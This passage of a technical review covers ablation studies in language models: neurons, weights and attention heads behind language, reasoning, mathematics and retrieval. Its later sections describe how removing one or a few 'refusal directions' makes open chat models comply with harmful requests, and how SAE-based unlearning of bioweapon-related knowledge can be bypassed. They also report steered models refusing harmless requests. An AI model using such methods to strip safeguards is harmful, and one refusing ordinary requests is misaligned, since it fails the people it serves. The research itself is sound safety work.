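*Double dissociation* rules out this explanation by requiring two lesions, one that harms task 1 but not task 2 and another that does the reverse. If task 1 were simply more fragile, the second lesion should have harmed it as well. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* describes the standard example from neuroscience, in which patients with lesions in Broca's area have trouble producing speech, whereas patients with lesions in Wernicke's area have trouble understanding it.

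Even a double dissociation does not prove that a system has separate modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites many studies in which networks without such modules produced double dissociations when damaged. In 1995, for example, Plaut simulated damage to a network that processed the spelling, meaning and sound of words. Damage to one pathway mainly impaired the processing of abstract words, and damage to another mainly impaired that of concrete words, but random damage to either pathway could produce either impairment. Someone who selected one striking case of each impairment could wrongly conclude that the network handles abstract and concrete words in separate places.

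This mistake is easier to avoid with language models. A patient's injury happens once, but an experimenter can damage copies of a model thousands of times and report the average effect. The experimenter can also check whether a lesion has the same effect on different tests of the same ability. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* searched for sets of attention heads whose removal makes a model's answer resemble the speech of someone with a particular aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. It ran the search once with a prompt about Cinderella and once with a prompt about a sandwich. Only one of the 18 sets it compared produced the intended impairment on both prompts, so the other 17 fell far short of disabling a linguistic competence.

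Damaging different types of component also causes different symptoms. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, damage to MLPs made replies vague, short or formulaic and made them stray from the prompt, while damage to attention weights caused a different pattern of symptoms. This is only weak evidence of a double dissociation, because the researchers compared symptoms in a model's replies rather than its scores on two separate abilities.

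### Forty-six tasks in six models

The broadest evidence of double dissociation in language models comes from Han and colleagues, who published their study in August 2026. They sorted 46 tasks into four domains that neuroscientists associate with different networks in the human brain:

- Eight language tasks, such as choosing "stand" or "stands" after "The actresses".
- Twenty formal-reasoning tasks in arithmetic, logic and short computer programs.
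- Nine physical-reasoning tasks, such as judging whether an object will float or sink.
- Nine social-reasoning tasks, such as inferring how someone feels after losing a competition.

The six models came from four families: Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama. Every task consists of pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers. One pair is "132 − 129 =", where the answer is 3, and "130 − 129 =", where it is 1. Han and colleagues call these the original and the alternative. They used them to find the neurons that matter for each task, with a method called *attribution patching*:

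1. They ran the model on both questions and recorded the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token before the answer.
2. They measured how strongly the model preferred the original answer (3) to the alternative answer (1), using the difference between the two answers' raw output scores.
3. They computed the gradient of this preference for each neuron, which is the rate at which the preference changes as the neuron's activation changes.
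4. They gave each neuron a score, added up its scores over all the pairs in the task, and kept the top 0.1% of neurons.

The score is a simple product:

score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the original question and 1 on the alternative, and its gradient is 0.2. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4, which estimates how far the preference for the right answer would fall if someone replaced the 3 with the 1. A neuron scores highly only if its activation differs between the two questions and the answer depends on that activation. The estimate assumes that the effect of changing an activation is proportional to the size of the change.

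The top 0.1% amounted to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons per task, depending on the model. Han and colleagues measured the overlap between two tasks' sets by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. For sets of 1,000 neurons, that would mean about 229 shared neurons within a domain and 58 across domains. Even within a domain, most of the neurons selected for one task are not in the set for another, so no single set of 0.1% of the neurons covers all of formal reasoning.

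To test what the neurons do, Han and colleagues disturbed the set selected for one task while the model worked on a different task, repeating this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. They did not test a set on the task used to select it, because some harm there would be unsurprising. Their results therefore measure how far damage spreads to related tasks, and the loss on the original task could be greater.

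On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The neurons selected for tasks in other domains are a good control, because they were equal in number and selected by the same method. The table gives the results for each domain, with accuracy before the ablation in the second column.

| Neurons selected for | Accuracy before | Drop in the same domain | Drop in other domains | Completeness in the same domain |
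|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 84% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points | 35% |
| Formal reasoning | 85% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points | 53% |
| Physical reasoning | 81% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points | 29% |
| Social reasoning | 83% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points | 14% |

The overall average drop of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, because the 20 formal tasks account for 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. If the four domains counted equally, the average would be 19.1 points. The evidence for a separate social domain is weaker, since the difference between 7.9 and 2.0 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.074).

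Together, the language and formal-reasoning results show a double dissociation. Disturbing language neurons hardly affected reasoning, and disturbing formal-reasoning neurons affected formal tasks much more than anything else. These results are averages over all pairs of tasks, rather than a few striking cases selected from them.

### How much of the ability the models lost

The completeness figures in the table depend on the chance level. A model gets credit for a pair of questions only if it prefers the right answer to both. Guessing would get each question right half the time, so it would get both right in 25% of pairs.

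But a model that lacks an ability can score below 25%. Han and colleagues also tested GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, which scored 3% on formal reasoning, 5% on physical reasoning and 9% on social reasoning. It tended to give the same answer to both questions in a pair, which makes one of them wrong. If an ablated model did the same, a total loss of the ability would bring its score close to zero, and the losses in the table would be even further from total.

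The starting accuracy is also slightly uncertain, because the paper describes keeping only the pairs that the intact model answered correctly. If the ablation tests used only these pairs, accuracy started at 100%. A fall of 32.0 points would then mean a loss of 43% of the formal ability if the scoring counted pairs, or 64% if it counted single questions. The loss was partial on any of these readings.

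GPT-2 also provided a check on the method. If the domains differed only in vocabulary, with people in one and materials in another, a weak model should show the same groups of neurons as a strong one. In GPT-2, only the language tasks formed a distinct group, and language was the only domain in which it performed above chance. Han and colleagues also grouped the tasks automatically by the wording of their prompts. The best of four measures of wording matched the four domains about half as well as grouping by shared neurons did (0.39 against 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match). But similar wording explains part of the overlap. When they controlled for the similarity of whole sentences, the effect of belonging to the same domain stayed significant but was much smaller than when they controlled for the other three measures.

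### Swapping values and deleting neurons

All the drops so far come from counterfactual ablation, which here means replacing the neurons' activations with those from the alternative question, so they are a poor estimate of what deleting the neurons would do.

In the subtraction example, the model receives "132 − 129 =" while the selected neurons hold the values they would have for "130 − 129 =". If these neurons carry the first number, the later layers receive 130 instead of 132, and the model may well answer 1. The scorer counts this as an error, even though the model subtracted correctly but used the wrong first number. A complete swap could therefore push accuracy well below chance, whereas a model that had only lost the information would have to guess.

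Han and colleagues repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-32B with mean and zero ablation, and the losses were much smaller than with swapping. For formal reasoning, swapping lowered accuracy on the domain's other tasks by 32.9 points, mean ablation by 8.0 and zero ablation by 6.2. For language, the corresponding losses were 19.6, 6.2 and 8.5 points. Zeroing the neurons for physical and social reasoning lowered accuracy by only 3.7 and 1.5 points.

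Zeroing the neurons, which amounts to deleting them, removed about 14% of Qwen2.5-32B's above-chance performance in language, 10% in formal reasoning, 7% in physical reasoning and 3% in social reasoning. These figures assume that the model's initial performance was near the six-model averages. Swapping made the losses look two to five times larger.

Zeroing a domain's neurons lowered accuracy in other domains by only 0.6 to 0.7 points, and zeroing the language neurons lowered accuracy in language about 12 times as much as in the other domains. Han and colleagues therefore have good evidence that different abilities rely on partly different neurons, but no evidence that deleting 0.1% of the neurons would disable any of these abilities.

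Deleting more neurons visibly changes what the model writes. In one demonstration, Han and colleagues zeroed 5% of the neurons in Qwen2.5-32B and asked how leaving a rubber band in a hot car would change it. Without the language neurons, the model reached the right physical conclusions but made errors in grammar and word forms. Without the physical-reasoning neurons, its grammar and word forms were correct but its physical conclusions were wrong. This is a double dissociation in free text, but it comes from a single question.

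### Mathematics after subtracting what other tasks need

School mathematics is the one case in which researchers report removing nearly all of an ability while leaving most others alone. Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, introduced a method called MathNeuro and tested it on five models with between one and eight billion parameters. It selects individual weights instead of whole neurons, and gives each weight a score:

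score = |weight| × norm of the activation it multiplies

To get the norm, the method squares the activation at each token, adds up the squares and takes the square root. A weight of 0.5 that multiplies an activation with a norm of 40 scores 20, so it outranks a weight of 2 that multiplies an activation with a norm of 5, which scores 10. The score measures how much signal passes through the weight but, unlike attribution patching, not whether that signal helps the model reach the right answer.

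A weight that scores highly on mathematics problems is not necessarily specific to mathematics. When Christ and colleagues zeroed the highest-scoring weights, the models failed at mathematics and everything else. MathNeuro therefore uses two lists. The first contains the highest-scoring weights in each layer on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The second contains the highest-scoring weights on an unrelated test, either MMLU or the reading comprehension test RACE. MathNeuro removes only the weights on the first list that are not on the second.

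In Llama-3.2-1B, each list held the top 15% of weights. Subtracting the MMLU list from the mathematics list left 1.51% of the model's parameters, and subtracting the RACE list left 1.84%, which is roughly 20 million weights in each case. Zeroing these weights removed nearly all of the model's ability to solve GSM8K problems. Its scores on MMLU and RACE fell about as much as when Christ and colleagues zeroed the same number of random weights. The other four models gave similar results.

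The model has to work out GSM8K's numerical answers in writing, so guessing scores close to zero and the loss was almost complete. But MMLU and RACE only require choosing between given options, so a general failure to write long answers could produce the same pattern. Llama-3.2-1B's reply to a sample GSM8K problem was indeed incoherent after the deletion.

Two other results make it less likely that the damaged model lost only its ability to write. It still wrote coherent replies to sample questions from MMLU and RACE. Christ and colleagues also report that the models lost their ability on three other sets of mathematics problems, which they had not used to select the weights. One of these, MathQA, is multiple-choice, so it comes closest to separating the loss of mathematics from the loss of writing.

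The selected weights were spread almost evenly over the layers of Llama-3.2-1B. Christ and colleagues infer that mathematical reasoning is spread throughout the network. But the method makes an even spread likely, because it puts the same percentage of each layer's weights on the mathematics list. Layers can then differ only in how many of those weights the subtraction removes from the list. Ranking all the weights in the model together would better test where the ability lies.

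Christ and colleagues tried eight list sizes, from the top 0.01% to the top 15%, and reported the one that worked best for each model, which also favours the method. For Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model, the best size was the top 1%, so MathNeuro removed an even smaller share of its weights than in the one-billion-parameter model.

When Christ and colleagues repeated their selection of weights in Llama-3.2-1B with different random samples of at least 100 questions, about 95% of the selected weights were the same. They also tried strengthening the selected weights instead of removing them. Multiplying them by 1.1, or by 1.01 in the largest model, raised GSM8K scores by three to six points without reducing scores on the other tests. Strengthening random weights also helped in some models, so this result is weaker evidence than the deletion that the selected weights have a specific role.

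Christ and colleagues compared MathNeuro with a method that Tang and colleagues published in 2024 for finding *language-specific neurons*, which are active mainly on text in one human language. Tang's method compares how often each neuron is active on different kinds of text. When applied to mathematics, it gave inconsistent results across models, possibly because French and Chinese texts have few words in common, while math word problems use ordinary language throughout. Even for human languages, these neurons are of limited use for controlling a model. In 2025, Mondal and colleagues found that changing them did not improve a model's performance on tasks in other languages.

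### Retrieval heads

To answer a question about a long document, a model must find the relevant passage and use its content in the answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, traced much of this work to a small set of attention heads they call *retrieval heads*. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one sentence, the needle, in a long irrelevant text and asks a question that only this sentence answers.

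A head counts as copying a token if two things are true as the model writes that token. The head must give its greatest attention to a token inside the needle, and that token must be the same as the one the model is writing. The head's retrieval score is the fraction of the needle that it copies:

retrieval score = needle tokens the head copies / all tokens in the needle

Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model. In models from four families, 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and 45% to 73% scored zero. Models kept mostly the same retrieval heads after further training for longer texts or for chat.

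When Wu and colleagues masked the 50 strongest retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads did much less damage. The ability declined in stages. One needle named eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as San Francisco's best activity. With some retrieval heads masked, a model's answer included the sandwich but left out the park. With all of them masked, the answer was still a fluent sentence, but it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead. The weaker heads could still supply part of the needle until they were masked too.

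The damage was fairly selective in Mistral-7B-Instruct, the model that Wu and colleagues tested on other tasks. Masking hardly changed its scores on MMLU and GSM8K when it answered directly, presumably because it relied on knowledge stored in its weights, but its scores dropped markedly when it reasoned step by step. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model must look back at the question and its own earlier text at each step. Many other abilities depend on retrieval, so removing it affects them too, even when the removed heads do nothing else.

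#### Models that read images

The original score does not work for images because a model cannot copy an answer word from a photograph. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead measured how much each head attends from the question to the evidence, whether the evidence is text or an image. They then replaced the question with "N/A", measured again and subtracted the result, to remove the attention that the evidence attracts regardless of the question.

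They searched for retrieval heads with four tasks, two with hidden text and two with hidden images. In Qwen3-VL-8B, an Alibaba model that reads text and images, the top 5% for each task was 58 heads. They then masked every head that was in the top 5% for at least one task. The paper does not give the size of this combined set, but it must be 58 to 232 heads, or 5% to 20% of the model's total.

On MMLongBench-Doc, a test with questions about long illustrated documents, masking these retrieval heads lowered the score from 48.2% to 5.7%. Masking random heads lowered it to 32.2%. If guessing scores close to zero, completeness is 88% for the retrieval heads and 33% for the random ones. On a second test, with questions about slides, masking the retrieval heads lowered the score from 71.2% to 8.9%, and masking random heads lowered it to 52.6%.

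Part of the loss is therefore general damage, and a stricter control suggests that this part is large. On a test that requires the model to find a hidden image, the intact model scored 55.0%. Masking 58 random heads lowered the score to 35.7%. When Li and colleagues drew the random heads from the same layers as the retrieval heads, the score fell to 22.8%, and masking the retrieval heads lowered it to 0.0%. The drop from masking random heads in those layers was more than half as large as the drop from masking the retrieval heads.

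The score of zero is also suspicious, because the task is to choose among candidate images and guessing would sometimes succeed. The masked model may often have picked none of them. On other tests it sometimes answered that the question did not contain enough information, although the necessary diagram was in the prompt.

Another experiment gives better evidence that the heads carry the retrieved content. Li and colleagues blocked only the route through these heads from the evidence to the question and the answer, instead of masking whole heads. Accuracy at finding hidden text fell from 100% to 20.6%, and accuracy at finding hidden images again fell from 55.0% to zero. General damage is a less likely explanation here, because the heads could still move information between all other parts of the text.

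Masking the combined set of heads also reduced scores on four tests of visual reasoning, by an average of 24.3 points when the model answered directly and 38.8 points when it reasoned step by step. Direct answers hardly suffered in the earlier finding, but that finding involved MMLU questions, which the model can answer from stored knowledge. A question about a diagram requires information from the diagram, even if the answer is one letter. Li and colleagues did not report how the masked model performs on knowledge questions without images, so it is uncertain how selective their ablation is.

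#### Differences between models

Some models concentrate retrieval in fewer heads than others. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) found high retrieval scores in a small set of heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a more even distribution in Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. They masked the retrieval heads, collected the poor answers the masked model gave, and trained the intact model to prefer its normal answers over the poor ones. On texts of 128,000 tokens, this raised the average score on a set of long-text tests by 2.28 points for Llama-3.1 and 0.89 points for Qwen3.

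Ma and Okazaki attribute the difference to the remaining heads compensating for the masked ones. When retrieval is spread more widely across heads, the remaining heads can compensate more, so masking spoils the answers less and the model has less to learn from the comparison. This explanation is an inference from the training results, not a direct measurement of what the masked models could still retrieve. If it is right, masking a fixed percentage of heads could disable retrieval in one model and only weaken it in another.

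### Completeness against selectivity

Removing more components usually makes the loss of an ability more complete, but the additional components tend to be less specific to that ability. Han and colleagues measured this in Qwen2.5-32B by changing the number of neurons they swapped. Swapping 0.05% of the neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 15.0 points in the target domain and 1.2 points in other domains. Swapping 5% lowered it by 43.0 and 16.6 points, about three and fourteen times as much.

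Li and colleagues found a similar limit for the heads that retrieve images. Masking the top 1% of these heads lowered the score on MMLongBench-Doc to 23.3%, masking 5% lowered it to 10.0%, and masking 10% to 3.3%. The share of answers in which the model got stuck repeating itself rose from 1.0% to 6.4% and then to 28.4%. Much of the last drop in score may therefore come from a general failure to write.

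The main cases differ in all three respects:

| Ability | Components removed | Completeness | Damage to other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning, activations swapped | 0.1% of MLP neurons | 53% | 3.0 points in other domains |
| Formal reasoning, neurons zeroed | 0.1% of MLP neurons | about 10% | 0.7 points in other domains |
| Language, neurons zeroed | 0.1% of MLP neurons | about 14% | 0.7 points in other domains |
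| School mathematics | 1.5% to 1.8% of all weights in a 1B model | close to 100% | about the same as removing random weights |
| Retrieval from text | 50 heads, about 5% | roughly half or more | small for direct answers, larger for step-by-step reasoning |
| Retrieval from illustrated documents | 5% to 20% of heads | 88% | 24.3 to 38.8 points on visual reasoning |

Mathematics comes closest to being removed completely and selectively. This may be partly because MathNeuro works on single weights, so it can remove one of a neuron's connections and keep the rest, whereas masking a head removes everything that head does. This explanation would fit with what Li and Subramani found, that sets of neurons were much more specific to one task than sets of whole heads and MLPs.

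Besides removing a different unit, MathNeuro removed a much larger share of the network than Han and colleagues did, from much smaller models, and its main test required long written answers. Zeroing the weights that MathNeuro selects in one of Han and colleagues' six models, and then running all 46 tasks, would allow a direct comparison. Because those tasks require only a short answer, the results would also show whether the deletion removes arithmetic itself or mainly the ability to write out a solution.

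## Single directions and sparse features that control a behaviour

Deleting neurons, weights or attention heads can weaken a skill such as arithmetic, while removing a single direction can change whether a model uses the skills it has. The best-studied example is refusal, the tendency of chat models to decline harmful requests, which one direction largely controls in many models. Sparse features are also directions, and researchers have tried to use small sets of them to make a model lose a body of knowledge, which is a harder task.

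### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. In each model they found a direction whose removal largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. Adding more of it made the model refuse harmless requests too. For example, one Gemma model, when asked for three benefits of yoga, replied that information about yoga could be dangerous.

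Removing the direction did not always stop refusals, so some models can refuse without it. The altered Llama-2 7B complied with only 22.6% of a set of harmful requests when given its default system prompt, compared with 79.9% without the prompt. For Qwen 72B, the system prompt made almost no difference (78.0% with it, 79.2% without).

The removal hardly changed the models' general abilities. Llama-3 70B's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where the largest model in each of the five families lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse.

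Much of that side effect seems to come from the choice of direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for directions that control refusal while leaving answers to harmless requests unchanged. Removing these directions instead reduced the drop in TruthfulQA score by about 40% on average, and from 7.5 points to 2.9 in Qwen2.5-14B.

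### A disposition, not a competence

Refusal controls whether a model uses abilities it already has. Removing the refusal direction involves no training, so it cannot teach the model anything new. It removes the model's tendency to refuse certain requests and leaves its abilities intact.

Removing the refusal direction doesn't disturb the skills the model was refusing to use, so the experiment can't show that skills have bottlenecks. The skill of writing malicious code, for example, might depend on ten components or be spread over a hundred thousand, and the result would be the same.

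A developer who wanted to use refusal to disable an ability would have to add the refusal direction instead of removing it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, tried adding 11 refusal directions. At the strength they chose for Gemma-2-9B, the model refused 92% to 100% of the prompts it should refuse, depending on the direction, but also 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. The blocked abilities would also return as soon as someone stopped adding the direction.

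*Minionese* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Zhao and colleagues found one direction for detecting that a request is harmful and another for the later step of refusing it. A model could still detect the harm when a manipulated prompt had suppressed the refusal.

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports that giving a model a compliant persona also suppresses refusal, even though the persona's direction is almost perpendicular to the refusal direction. The *cosine* between the two directions, which would be 1 if they were identical, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite, was −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model. The persona therefore probably changes what later layers write along the refusal direction, since two nearly perpendicular directions can't simply cancel each other.

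### One direction or several

The direction that controls refusal varies with the reason for refusing. Joad and colleagues studied 11 directions taken from different kinds of request, including hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete questions and tasks that a language model can't perform. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of the directions raised the refusal rate similarly, but the wording of the refusals varied. Some directions led to refusals emphasising that the model was not human, and others led to moral judgements or professional disclaimers.

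Sparse features may explain why such different directions have the same main effect. Joad and colleagues found a small set of features that were active in many kinds of refusal, and many more that were specific to one or a few kinds. Each direction seems to be a different mixture of largely the same features.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found a similar structure when they compared refusing a harmful request with admitting ignorance. They wrote 213 groups of four closely matched prompts, each with a harmful prompt, an unanswerable prompt, and a harmless, answerable version of each. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. A classifier trained to detect safety refusals was right 80% to 86% of the time on admissions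 of ignorance. A classifier trained on admissions of ignorance was right only 58% to 63% of the time on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues conclude that the model first commits to refusing and that later layers supply the reason.

#### Why more directions need not mean redundancy

If several directions control refusal, the others will keep it working after one is removed only if each can support refusal without the rest, just as components A and B could each supply the same answer.

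Wollschläger and colleagues found *cones* of refusal directions. A cone consists of a few perpendicular directions and every mixture of them with positive weights. They required that removing any single direction in a cone make the model answer harmful requests, which wouldn't happen if the remaining directions could take over. The directions therefore don't back each other up, and having more of them gives an attacker more ways to disable refusal.

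Wollschläger and colleagues also showed that perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent. Later layers combine them, so removing one can change how far the activations extend along another. They still found several independent refusal directions under a stricter test that accounts for these effects.

Joad and colleagues removed each of the 11 directions separately from three models and tested them on a mixed set of prompts that the intact models refused. In 26 of the 33 cases, fewer than 20% of the refusals disappeared. But removing one direction that represented all 11 kinds of request eliminated 87.1% of refusals in Qwen-7B, 81.1% in Gemma-2-9B and 69.5% in Llama-3-8B. Most of the refusals that survived the narrower ablations therefore depended on a shared direction that those ablations had missed, so their survival is not evidence of redundancy.

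Newer models provide better evidence of redundancy. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) tested Qwen3, a family of reasoning models. With one direction removed, the 4-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 52% of harmful requests, the 8-billion model to 20% and the 14-billion model to 6%. Removing five directions raised these figures to 92%, 73% and 19%. Removing up to ten random directions from the two larger models had no effect, so the increases in those models depended on which directions were removed.

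When Winninger removed only the other directions and kept the main one, the effect was much weaker. Adding the third or fourth direction to a model's activations did not clearly make the model refuse, so the role of those two directions remains uncertain.

Winninger attributes the difference to model size. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Arditi and colleagues largely disabled refusal in a much larger, 72-billion-parameter model from an earlier Qwen generation by removing one direction. The training of the newer models may matter more. The exact percentages depend on another language model's judgement of which answers are harmful, which Winninger considers the study's main weakness. Even so, nobody has yet shown that refusal in Qwen3-14B has a bottleneck of five directions or fewer.

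### Why refusal concentrates in one direction

Refusing harmful requests depends heavily on one direction, even though the requests cover very different subjects. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, attributes this partly to the training examples, in which the replies to all these requests tend to begin with the same words, such as "I'm sorry".

In the simplest form of refusal training, the model sees a harmful request and learns to predict a written refusal token by token. For each token in its vocabulary, the model has a vector that it compares with the last layer's activation to decide how probable that token is. When the model is learning the first token of a refusal, the gradient with respect to that activation is

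gradient = average token vector − vector of the correct first token

where the average weights each token by the probability the model currently gives it. Training moves the activation in the opposite direction to the gradient, and so towards the vector of the correct token. If every refusal starts with "I", then requests about weapons, fraud and malware all push the activation towards the vector for "I".

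#### Stable rank

Labunets measures this concentration with the *stable rank* of a matrix that has one row for each training example:

stable rank = sum of all squared singular values / largest squared singular value

We can picture each row as an arrow. The numerator is the total squared length of the arrows. The denominator is the part of this total that lies along the direction in which the arrows extend most. If all the arrows lie on one line, the two are equal and the stable rank is 1. If the total is divided equally among ten perpendicular directions, the stable rank is 10.

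For the first tokens of refusals, the stable rank has a simple formula. Let *E* be a matrix with *N* rows, one for each refusal, and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Each row contains a 1 in the column of the refusal's first token and zeros elsewhere. The squared singular values of *E* are the eigenvalues of *E*ᵀ*E*, a square table with a row and a column for every token:

1. The entry for two different tokens counts the refusals that start with both of them. No refusal can do that, so the entry is zero.
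2. The entry for a token paired with itself counts the refusals that start with that token.
3. The table therefore has nonzero entries only on its diagonal, which means that its eigenvalues are simply these counts.
4. The counts add up to *N*, because every refusal has exactly one first token.

The result is

stable rank of *E* = *N* / largest token count

The stable rank depends on how common the most frequent opening token is, not on how many different openings there are. If 90 out of 100 refusals share an opening token, the stable rank is 100/90, or 1.11, however varied the other ten are. If ten openings are equally common, it is 100/10, or 10. If 50 refusals begin with "I" and the other 50 each begin with a different word, there are 51 openings, but the stable rank is only 2.

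#### From first tokens to activations

This formula is exact for the training targets, but the refusal direction is a property of the model's activations. The vectors of different tokens are not perpendicular, and the average token vector in the gradient can also change the stable rank. The gradient then passes back through many layers before it reaches those where removing a direction works best.

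Labunets proves a limit on how much each layer can change the stable rank, but the limit is too loose to show that varied openings lead to more varied gradients in the middle of the network. If each layer stretches some directions up to twice as much as others, it can multiply or divide the stable rank by up to 4, so the eight layers between the 15th and the 7th could change it by a factor of up to 4⁸, or 65,536. The evidence for this link therefore comes mainly from measurements in one model, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct. In nine settings with different mixtures of openings, the stable rank of the gradients was between 1.9 and 2.5 times as high at layer 7 as at layer 15, so varied openings did lead to more varied gradients at layer 7.

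Labunets also compared the activation changes caused by small training steps with the differences between the model's activations on refused and harmless prompts. For 60 refused prompts, both had a stable rank of about 1 to 3. The main direction of the activation changes had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction, ignoring sign. First tokens therefore explain part of the refusal direction but leave much of it unexplained.

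A result from another model fits this account. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examined a late-layer direction in Qwen3-1.7B that distinguishes admissions of ignorance from wrong answers. The ten tokens it favoured most were all versions of "as", and the next was "there", the model's second most common way to begin a refusal. The study did not test whether the same direction also controls refusal of harmful requests.

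Other evidence suggests that refusal does not come only from refusal training. According to Joad and colleagues, Kissane and colleagues found in 2024 that models often refuse harmful requests before chat training, and that a chat model's refusal direction also works in its base model. Training may therefore strengthen an existing direction. Labunets found little refusal and no effective refusal direction in the base version of OLMo, so whether the direction exists before training may vary between models.

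#### Training with varied openings

If common openings cause the concentration, more varied openings should make refusal harder to remove. To test this, Labunets trained five versions of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The training refusals began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different tokens, depending on the version, with each token used about equally often. Labunets compared the versions at the first point in training where each refused at least 60% of the questions. With more openings, the activations had a higher stable rank and removing one direction eliminated fewer refusals.

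Labunets followed two of the versions throughout training. Removing a direction lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points in the version with 8 openings and 37.5 points in the version with 16. If the rates refer to the 40 training questions, these drops equal 22 and 15 questions, a difference of only seven. The effect also weakened in both versions as training continued, so the amount of training matters as well as the variety of openings.

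The test covers only one small model that could already refuse, and only the removal of a single direction. Labunets left open whether removing several directions would defeat the more varied refusals, as it did in Qwen3-8B. Varying the openings is a promising way to make refusal more robust and requires few resources, alongside methods that train a model directly to keep refusing after ablation. This experiment doesn't show how well varied openings would work in a large model.

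### Removing knowledge through sparse features

A sparse feature that responds to one subject might be used to limit what a model knows about that subject. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tested this idea on two Gemma models of about two billion parameters. They used the biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. That left 172 of the 1,273 questions for the older model.

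They first tested one feature, which responds to text about evolution and natural selection, on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the feature set to zero, the model still gave the right answer a probability above 99%. The answer changed only when they forced the feature to a negative value whenever it was active. At about −18 to −20, the model gave a particular wrong answer a probability above 99%. The feature's highest normal value on the biology texts was 10.88, so these values were a strong push in the opposite direction.

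Setting a feature to zero removes its contribution, and the model did not need this feature's contribution to produce the answer. A negative value adds a signal that the model would not normally produce, which can override the knowledge without removing it. The model was confident in one wrong answer, which suggests that it had not simply lost the information and started guessing.

To cover more of the test, Farrell and colleagues changed several features at once in the newer model, Gemma-2-2B. Changing 10 to 20 features was enough to make it fail a large part of the questions, and changing 10 disturbed its predictions of ordinary web text less than changing 20 or 50 did. But the changes also lowered its scores on unrelated subjects such as history and geography. At similar levels of forgetting, they lowered those scores more than Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) did, a method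 that retrains a model to scramble its activations on hazardous texts. The changes disturbed web-text prediction less than RMU did.

As a control, Farrell and colleagues still intervened each time a chosen feature became active, but pushed the activations along the direction of a random feature instead. This caused much less forgetting in Gemma-2-2B. In the older model, the random directions worked as well as the biology ones, so the forgetting there may have come from disturbing the activations, whatever the direction.

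#### Larger dictionaries

Some of the side effects could occur because a single feature responds to both dangerous and harmless biology, so suppressing it affects both. An autoencoder with a larger *dictionary*, meaning more features, might separate the two better.

Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) tested this in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*. They first taught facts about invented authors to four models with between 117 million and one billion parameters. To make a model forget one author, they chose the 50 to 500 features that responded most strongly to that author compared with the others. They reduced the most specific feature to about 2% of its normal value and the rest by less. They divided the increase in the model's prediction error on the chosen author by the increase on the others.

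In GPT-2 Large, this ratio was 1.08 with 4,000 features in the dictionary, so the damage was almost the same for all authors. With 64,000 features, the ratio was 5.52. The same change in dictionary size raised the ratio from 3.08 to 6.06 in Llama-3.2-1B but lowered it slightly in GPT-2 Small, from 2.34 to 2.03. Hatua and colleagues attribute the improvement in the larger models to better separation between the features active on different authors. In GPT-2 Large, the overlap between the relevant features active on the chosen author and those active on the others fell from 90% to 47%.

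Part of the improvement may arise because larger dictionaries usually let the autoencoder copy the activations more accurately. The edited model runs on this imperfect copy, but it is compared with the original model, which uses the activations themselves. Copying errors therefore add to the damage on all authors and pull the ratio towards 1. Smaller errors would raise the ratio even if the features were no better separated. The right baseline would be the model with the autoencoder in place but no features suppressed.

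The ratio also does not show how complete the forgetting was, because a ratio of 6 could come from a large or very small loss of knowledge. Like the method of Farrell and colleagues, this one works only while the autoencoder is running. It could limit what users get from a model on a company's servers, but anyone with the model file could leave the autoencoder out.

#### Writing the change into the weights

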